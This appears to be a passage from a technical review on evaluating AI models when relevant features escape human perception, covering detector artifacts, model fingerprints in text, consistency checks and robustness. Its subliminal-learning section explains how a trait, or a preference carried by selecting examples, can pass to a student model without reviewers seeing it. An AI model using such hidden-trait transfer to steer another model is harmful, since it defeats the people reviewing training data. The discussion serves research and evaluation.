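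A detector's accuracy can even rise for the wrong reason. *BIAS-ID* (2026) compressed both photographs and generated pictures and found that a detector called AIDE became more accurate as compression increased, because its scores shifted towards "real" for both kinds of image. If a detector initially labels too many photographs as fake, such a shift corrects more errors than it causes. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a similar improvement and traced part of it to file formats and most of the rest to a single generator whose small, enlarged pictures interact oddly with compression.

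*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that detectors that work on fully generated pictures, including one meant to use a picture's meaning, performed very badly when software had generated only one region. According to the paper, this is because they respond to how the whole picture was processed. To reduce these problems, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests detectors on uncompressed files and on generated pictures that closely match the content of real ones.

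#### How well people detect generated pictures

Recent studies disagree widely about how well people identify AI-generated images, mainly because they used different pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people classify portraits and other pictures that he had selected for difficulty, and they were right 54% of the time. The title slightly overstates the result, because 54% accuracy over about 4,660 answers would be more than five standard errors above guessing if the answers were independent.

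*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports results for everyday scenes and for more unusual ones. For portraits, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large online study in which people judged one face at a time, with generated faces from GPT-4o and Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives the accuracy of people on faces from these two generators. The last column is $d'$, calculated here from the average rates:

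| Pictures | Photographs recognised as real | Generated pictures recognised | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual scenes | 79.4% | 39.6% | 0.56 |
| Everyday scenes | 80.1% | 58.3% | 1.05 |
| Portraits | 85.7% | 84.7% | 2.09 |

On the unusual scenes, people called most generated pictures real, but they were not guessing, since they called only 21% of photographs fake. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people recognised 56% of generated pictures after seeing a few labelled examples, up from 42%, and mistook fewer photographs for fakes.

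These judges measured whether a picture has visible flaws, which is useful for predicting whether it will convince an audience. Their answers do not establish where a picture came from, because a good generator may leave no visible flaws. The detectors trained on uneven datasets do not establish this either, because they partly measured how the file was saved.

### Which model wrote a passage

A model's choice of words can identify it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 others from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

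To find out which cues make this possible, the researchers altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
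| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice is nearly enough to tell the models apart, even without word order. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy. But accuracy still exceeded 90% after paraphrasing and translation replaced many of those words, so the models' responses must also differ in content and level of detail. As with the filtered X-rays, each version had its own classifier, so the table does not show which cues the first one used.

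The differences are smaller between closely related models. The researchers could identify which of four different-sized models in one family had written a response 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Responses that one model generated with different sampling settings (rules for picking the next word at random) were barely distinguishable.

Few of these cues are literally imperceptible. Anyone can read "certainly" at the start of a GPT-4o response or "based on the text" in one from Claude. But to identify the model, a reader would have to know how often each model uses such phrases, and naming the dataset a picture came from requires the same kind of knowledge. A judge may well be right that two answers are equally helpful, even though a second model can identify which system wrote each one. Removing the models' names therefore does not guarantee a blind comparison when the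 grader is a model. Asking for plain text reduced the accuracy of identifying the source only slightly, from 96.3% to 91.4% among four smaller models.

Models trained on the text also pick up these habits. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, one on responses from Llama and one on responses from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

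### Subliminal learning

A reader could at least notice an inherited habit of phrasing in the training data. *Subliminal learning* is the case in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits Cloud and colleagues with first showing it, in 2025. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a trait, for example with the instruction "You love owls".
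2. Have it continue short sequences of numbers, such as "998, 799, 388".
3. Train a second model, the student, on these sequences without showing it the instruction.
4. Ask the student about animals.

According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student then names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions. The paper describes the training data as showing little or no trace of the preference to human readers or language-model judges. The picture-counting experiment by Hatami and colleagues is a later version of this experiment with vision-language models.

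#### Why the shared starting model matters

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason, which takes a few lines of algebra. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that training gives the teacher a small change $d$, so that its parameters become $\theta_0 + d$. On any input, its output then differs from the starting model's by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each parameter affects each part of the output. If the student takes one small step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by about

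$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A product of zero or more means the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If the teacher's change was a small training step towards a preference for owls, then training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers cannot, to a first approximation, weaken the student's preference for owls, and will usually strengthen it.

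A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. The parameter $a$ is the model's preference for owls, and the model's number output is $a + 2b$. The teacher and student both start with $a = b = 0$. Training raises the teacher's $a$ to 0.1, so its number output becomes 0.1. The student trains only on that output. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so the student ends at $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.04$. It now matches the teacher's output and has a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student had started from a different model, whose number output was $-a + 2b$, the same training would have given $a = -0.02$, slightly reducing its preference for owls.

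The algebra applies to small changes and to a student trained on the teacher's full output, whereas real students take many training steps and are trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled. The argument also explains the effect only by analogy when the teacher merely has an instruction in its prompt, because that teacher's parameters are the same as the starting model's.

#### Later replications

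The effect is real but less dependable than the owl example suggests. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) repeated the experiment with teachers instructed through their prompts and found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Transfer failed altogether for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". The paper also proposes a more reliable way to produce the effect, so these failures do not show that complex traits cannot transfer.

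A trait can pass between models even without a shared starting model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites 2026 work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. An evaluator can therefore lower the risk, but not eliminate it, by using a teacher and a student from different families.

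In a related method called logit-linear selection, the teacher scores examples in an existing collection instead of writing new ones. The student then trains on the examples that agree best with a teacher that has been told to hold some preference. A person could have written every example in good faith. The selection carries the preference, so a reviewer who reads the examples one by one won't find it.

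As with the picture-counting data, reviewers can confirm that the material follows the rules, but they cannot tell how it will change a particular student model, because the effect also depends on that model's parameters.

### Pictures altered to resist training

The owner of a picture may want people to see it without models learning from it. *Unlearnable examples* are training data that someone has altered for this purpose. An ordinary adversarial perturbation makes a trained model's error larger. This kind makes the error smaller, during training:

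$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the error of the model $f_\theta$ on picture $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\delta$ is the alteration. The inner search finds a faint pattern that makes each answer very easy to predict. A model trained on the altered pictures can rely on the patterns and learn little about the pictures' content, so it does badly on pictures without the patterns. The owner deliberately creates the kind of link between a trace and a label that arises by accident in datasets of JPEG and PNG files.

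*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to vision-language models. This is harder because these models can also learn from the text beside the picture and already recognise most things from earlier training. The paper's system, MMGuard, therefore alters the picture, inserts a short trigger into the text, and steers the model's attention towards both. It uses several models at once to prepare the alterations, since an owner rarely knows which model someone will train. The researchers report that MMGuard consistently worsened training results across nine open models and six datasets, and withstood several attempts to remove the protection. Earlier unlearnable examples were easier to defeat, for instance with software that cleans pictures before training.

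They describe the picture's alteration as imperceptible, but a reader may notice the words added to the text, even without understanding their purpose.

A person who screens such data would correctly confirm that the pictures are clear and the answers are right, but this would not show that the data are useful for training. The training error would also mislead the developer, because it falls quickly while the model learns the patterns. The damage appears only when someone tests the model on unaltered pictures from another source.

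## Designing an evaluation that does not rest on perception alone

Judges cannot report features they do not perceive, so an evaluation that relies on judges needs other evidence about those features. Most of that evidence comes from comparing files and answers, which software can do with few resources.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer wants to test a model that uses photographs of crashed cars to detect bent frames. Drivers send their photographs through an app that compresses them, while garages send theirs straight from a camera. Garages see the worse crashes, so a lack of compression predicts a bent frame, and someone looking through the photographs would probably never notice the difference in compression.

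### A procedure in eight steps

1. Save the exact input that the model receives, after all resizing, cropping and compression, together with the model's version and settings.
2. Show the judges that same version where possible. If they need the original, collect their answers to the two versions separately.
3. Give all photographs the same format, size and processing before comparing groups, such as drivers' and garages' photographs.
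4. Measure what the judges can perceive. To claim that they cannot see a change, use an equivalence test, as SCOOTER did for altered photographs.
5. Change the suspected feature, keep the visible content fixed, and count how many of the model's answers change.
6. Repeat the evaluation on data where the feature and the label are unrelated. The insurer could pick each photograph's compression setting at random.
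7. Score the answers against a recorded outcome or an instrument where one exists. A workshop can measure whether a frame is bent, whatever the photograph seems to show.
8. Report what the evaluation did not test.

The first step can matter more than it seems to. Some vision-language models use a picture's dimensions to decide how finely to divide it, so one extra row of pixels can change how many tokens the model receives. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect. The researchers take two versions of a picture that differ by one pixel in height or width and fall on opposite sides of such a boundary. As a control, they take another pair that also differs by one pixel but stays on one side. For each kind of pair they compute the *correctness-flip rate*,

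$$\text{CFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s_i^{(1)} - s_i^{(2)}\big|,$$

where $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the rate is higher for pairs that cross the boundary, crossing it adds instability. The researchers also run the same picture under both settings, which separates the effect of the setting from that of the pixel. An evaluator who kept only the original photograph might not know which setting the model had used.

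### Equalising the files on both sides

The third step is easy to get wrong by converting only one group. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews, using 169,751 genuine photographs and 16,776 generated ones. The website had saved the genuine photographs as WebP files, while the generated ones were JPEGs. They scored the detector by PR-AUC, which is 1 if the detector ranks every generated photograph above every genuine one, and about 0.09 here if it ranks them at random.

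Their best model scored 0.9999, but its score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test pictures to WebP. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 after the same conversion, which suggests that it had not destroyed the evidence, although those detectors were already weak on these pictures.

To fix this, the researchers also converted the generated pictures to WebP before training. The retrained model scored 0.9976 on converted pictures, but it caught only 24.7% of generated pictures in their original files, giving them a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. It had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' own conversion, which only the generated pictures had gone through. When the researchers put both groups through the same final resizing and WebP compression, PR-AUC on the original files rose by 0.176.

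Even after this, enough traces remained for a classifier using 44 hand-designed pixel statistics to separate the groups with a PR-AUC of 0.7145, compared with 0.254 for random ranking. Kuturin and colleagues also saved 3,000 test files in eight different ways, and a third of the files crossed the final detector's decision threshold in at least one of those versions.

They also carried out a version of the sixth step. They chose each file's compression using a scrambled version of its name, which is unrelated to whether the picture is genuine. The final detector scored 0.9769 on these files, and the badly repaired one scored 0.8459. The insurer could do the same with its photographs.

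An evaluation can also break the link between a visible feature and the answer that usually goes with it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) collected pictures that violate common expectations, so that a model cannot do well by giving the usual answer. People answered 96% of the questions correctly, and the best closed model answered about 60% correctly. Part of this gap may come from ordinary difficulty in recognising things, which a matched set of unsurprising pictures would help to measure.

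### A worked example: re-encoding 1,000 photographs

Suppose the insurer takes 1,000 photographs as the model receives them and saves each one again at a slightly lower JPEG quality. In a two-choice test, judges do no better than guessing, and an equivalence test puts their accuracy below 55%. The model gives a different answer for 80 photographs:

| | Right after re-encoding | Wrong after re-encoding |
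|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 860 | 40 |
| **Wrong before** | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy is 90% both times, which hides the effect. The rate of changed answers is 8%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000}},$$

or about 6.3% to 9.7%.

Suppose 20 answers also change when the insurer sends the original 1,000 files to the model again. Re-encoding then accounts for about 6 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 8. This correction is unnecessary if the model always gives the same answer to the same file.

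The average can also hide a problem concentrated in one group of photographs. If 70 of the 80 changes fall among 200 photographs from one phone model, the rate is 35% for that phone and about 1% for the rest. An insurer that ignored this would treat drivers differently depending on which phone they own.

Even if no answers had changed, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no changes in 1,000 photographs is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%, and a company that processes a million photographs a year would get about 3,000 answers that depend on compression.

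Trying many alterations creates another problem, because some answers may change by chance. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested a small vision-language model with several changes that preserve meaning, some of them plainly visible, such as rotation and added text. Added text changed the answer for about 24% of images, and at least one alteration changed it for 37.6%. The second kind of figure grows with the number of attempts. If answers change at random 2% of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one changed answer for about 18% of images, even if no alteration has any effect. The insurer should report each alteration separately and run the unaltered files as many times as the altered ones.

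For the last step, the insurer might write that it tested JPEG qualities from 60 to 95 on photographs from two phone models and one camera, that judges used laptops and could zoom, and that it did not test other formats, night photographs or changes in sharpening. A reader can then tell that the evaluation did not cover answers about sharpened night photographs.

### What can stand in for a judge

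#### A second model or a detector

A second model might respond to features that people miss, but it may be a poor check on the first because both may respond to the same hidden feature. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that moving a picture by a few pixels could change the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also found that the stability of small open models' answers could be used to predict, with high precision, whether a large closed model would be right. This makes small models useful for choosing which pictures to check by hand. It also suggests that models have trouble with many of the same pictures, either because they share sensitivities or because those pictures are hard for any model.

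Agreement between two models is less informative when they share errors. If each model is wrong on 10% of pictures and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If they make the same errors, both are wrong on 10%, and comparing their answers catches none of those errors. The insurer can choose a second model with different training data and preprocessing, and run the re-encoding test on it too.

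A detector may have learned a trace, as Kuturin and colleagues' first two models did. Some detectors provide a heatmap highlighting the suspicious part of a picture, and a moderator could easily take it as proof that the detector uses something visible. To check, Kuturin and colleagues removed the highlighted area and measured whether the detector's score fell more than when they removed an area highlighted by a map made without reference to the detector. For the badly repaired detector, no heatmap had a measurable advantage over a random one. For the final detector, 12 of 17 heatmap methods did better on locally edited pictures, but only 8 did on fully generated ones.

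#### Consistency checks

A *consistency check* asks a model several related questions whose right answers must fit together, so it can expose an error when nobody knows what the right answers are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define it with two conditions that people can verify. If inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ stand in a relation $P$, then the true answers must stand in a relation $Q$, and the model $f$ is consistent if

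$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots\big).$$

If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the two figures is wrong, though comparing them doesn't show which.

Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, gives equivalent positions the same rating. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Even a beginner can see that those ratings conflict. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions from criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail on the original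 record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

As a consistency check, the insurer could re-encode a photograph and test whether the model gives the same answer. It could also add further visible damage to a photograph and check that the model does not become more confident that the frame is straight.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) later tested whether consistency goes along with accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They scored language models' forecasts by how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against their contradictions. Scores for contradictions about conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The simplest check, that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, did much worse, with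 correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

Some of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it corrected for, but it did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks without using any information about the questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced one kind of contradiction by 75% but made its answers to a question and its negation less consistent.

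A model can also give stable answers because it ignores the image. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) asked models whether a statement about an image was true and then whether its negation was. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer to both every time, so on those questions it would pass any test that re-encodes the image and checks that the answer stays the same. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves in fewer than 10% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 87% despite good overall scores. An evaluator therefore needs some checks in which the answer should stay the same and others in which it should change.

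#### Errors that are consistent

A model that makes the same mistake every time passes any check that requires equal answers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which mistakes these checks miss in models that read charts. Software redraws a chart from altered data, so the evaluator knows how the correct answer must change without knowing the correct answer for the original chart.

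Suppose a bar stands at 10 and the model reads every bar as twice its height, so it answers 20. If the software triples the data, the bar stands at 30 and the model answers 60, which is three times its first answer, so it passes. If the software instead adds 5, the bar stands at 15 and the model answers 30. Its answer should have risen by 5, to 25, so the check catches the mistake. A model that adds 4 to every bar passes when the software adds 5 but fails when the software triples the data.

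In general, suppose the model reports $e(a)$ when the true answer is $a$, and the edit changes the true answer from $a$ to $\varphi(a)$. The check misses the mistake when

$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a)).$$

If an edit should leave the answer unchanged, $\varphi(a) = a$ and the two sides are always equal, so more edits of that kind cannot reveal a consistent mistake. Using both edits that multiply the answer and edits that add to it catches every mistake of the form $e(a) = \alpha a + \beta$. Khanbayov and Kurban sorted 200 wrong answers by hand, and 151 had this form.

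The other 49 were mix-ups between labels. If a model always confuses bars A and B, swapping those two labels will not reveal it, because the model's mistake swaps in the same way. Moving every label along by one place works better. On 150 charts with six labels, this caught 44% of label errors, compared with 5.3% for swapping. The experiment supports using the shift, but it does not confirm the paper's theoretical eightfold figure, which the paper presents as a match. In the theory, swapping misses 48 of the 720 possible rearrangements and shifting misses 6, so the eightfold ratio is between misses, while the experiment compared catches. If all rearrangements were equally likely, the two methods would catch 93% and 99%.

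The method needs the data behind the picture, which the insurer does not have for a photograph of a car. Suppose its model classifies a frame as bent whenever the photograph comes from a garage's camera, and re-encoding leaves the camera's trace intact. The model will pass, and the insurer will find the error only by comparing the model's answers with measurements of the frames. Fluri and colleagues note that finding no bugs does not mean there are none.

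### Whether a different model removes the problem

Developers can also change how they train the model, which raises the question of whether evaluators could then stop worrying about hidden features.

Stronger augmentation is the most direct method. Training on pictures with altered colour and blur made CLIP-style encoders retain less information about how images had been processed, as described earlier. But a model mainly learns to ignore the alterations its developers included. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained an image classifier on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The classifier handled patterns with a new structure but not patterns with new colours. Six people named the objects correctly more than 93% of the time at every strength of one such pattern. The experiment is only indirect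 evidence about hidden features because these patterns are visible. Still, a developer who trains a model on JPEG compression should test it separately on WebP.

Robust training does not fully solve the problem either. It can make a model insensitive to details that people see and need, and the outputs of the robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested still differed from people's judgments on many pictures.

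#### Training on human similarity judgements

Some researchers train models on what people find similar. They show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. A model's similarity score for pictures $i$ and $j$, written $s_{ij}$, comes from comparing their embeddings, and the model's probability that picture $k$ is the odd one is

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

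If a cat and a dog score 2 together and each scores 0 with a lorry, the model gives the lorry a 79% chance of being the odd one out. Training adjusts the embeddings so that the model assigns a higher probability to the choices people made.

This can teach a model which visible differences matter to people, but there is little reason to expect it to remove hidden features. People's choices depend only on what they perceive, so if all the animals are JPEGs and all the vehicles are PNGs, a model that compares file formats will pick the lorry, as people do, and training will reward it. To discourage this, the training set needs cases where format and content conflict, such as two copies of one cat photograph in different formats next to a lorry. The answer in such cases is obvious, so software can generate as many as needed without asking people, which is a form of data augmentation. An evaluator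 should therefore still run the re-encoding test on a model trained this way.

#### Correcting answers after training

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity without changing its trained weights. The researchers collect pairs of nearly identical pictures that receive different answers and find the directions in which the model's internal numbers differ between the two. When the model is close to undecided on a new picture, software weakens its activity in those directions. The method needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and known kind of alteration. It aims to restore the answer the model gave to the original picture, so if a compression trace led to a wrong answer there, a successful correction makes that wrong answer more stable.

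#### Scale

Larger vision models, and those trained on more data, tend to misclassify altered images less often, though the improvement with data is slow. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures that each model had classified correctly, using patterns, added objects, artistic styles and ordinary damage such as noise, and measured how often the model then got them wrong. This error rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower errors by only about 13 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59), so neither figure isolates the effect of data or size.

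The most reliable model, a large version of DINOv2, still failed in 10.3% of cases. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. The researchers attribute this to DINOv2's more carefully selected training images, although the models also differ in design and training method.

### Matching human accuracy in a different way

A model that is as accurate as people may still use different features. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence. Common robustness tests use blur, noise and compression, which already appear in the billions of web pictures that models train on. The researchers therefore invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from many tiny unrelated pictures, cutting it into bent vertical lines, or covering it with stickers. They had 58 vision models and 19 people sort the distorted pictures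 into 16 categories. The people completed 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory.

The best models matched or beat the best people overall. People were competitive on the mosaics, the vertical lines and a distortion that resembles a broken screen, and they beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model did much better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of bright and dark squares. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models a little, but that is unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

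To find out whether models and people fail on the same pictures, the researchers used *error consistency*,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If a model and a person are each right 80% of the time, chance gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 76% of pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.25. It is 1 if they make their errors on exactly the same pictures.

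Error consistency, which measures whether people and models fail on the same pictures, ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older, less accurate models. Models had caught up with people in accuracy, but their errors had not become more like people's. Some of the mismatch is noise, because people also make slips, so the fair comparison is with how consistent two people are with each other. Even high error consistency would not prove that a model uses the same features as people, because the test may never vary a feature that people cannot perceive.

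Li, Klein and colleagues also trained one large model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on the stickers, but hardly changed on ordinary photographs. They suspect it learned features that people do not use, which is plausible but untested. An evaluator could test this by measuring whether the model's errors became less like people's as its accuracy rose.

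People are clearly better than AI models at recognizing an object when only its outline is left. In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to the news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, some pictures were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some repeated a small object until its outline was lost. No network matched people's pattern of successes across all conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. When the researchers filled the outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses, people still named the animals easily, while most models gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Models trained on pictures and text came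 closer to people overall than other models did, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) broke the outlines of objects into fragments. Fifty people still recognised the objects with high accuracy, while most of the more than 1,000 models tested failed. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* gave the outline of one object the texture of another. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 35% for five leading networks. The researchers told people to go by shape but did not tell the networks. However, the networks named either the shape or the texture correctly in only about 61% of trials, so the instruction cannot explain the whole difference.

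These studies show that whether a model reaches human accuracy depends on which information a picture keeps. They do not measure how much models rely on features people cannot perceive, because all of these distortions are visible. Most of these models are older than the best systems of late 2026, so the exact gaps may have narrowed. A model and a panel of assessors that both score 90% may fail on quite different cars, and the insurer can check this by listing which photographs each gets wrong.

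### When people are the right standard

Some questions are about what people perceive, so only people's judgments can answer them. For example, a company may want to know whether callers hear a difference between two ways of compressing speech. A model may detect a real difference between the recordings, but if callers cannot hear it, the model's result is the wrong answer to the company's question. The same applies to whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, whether an edited portrait still looks like its subject, and whether a perturbed picture of a cat still looks like a cat.

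The company should test people on the phones they use and in the noisy places where they make calls, and play the recordings in random order without saying which is which. It should include people with good hearing, since an average can hide a few listeners who are bothered by the difference. If a transcription model will also process the calls, the company needs a second test that compares the transcripts, because callers' ratings cannot show whether the new compression makes the model transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty".
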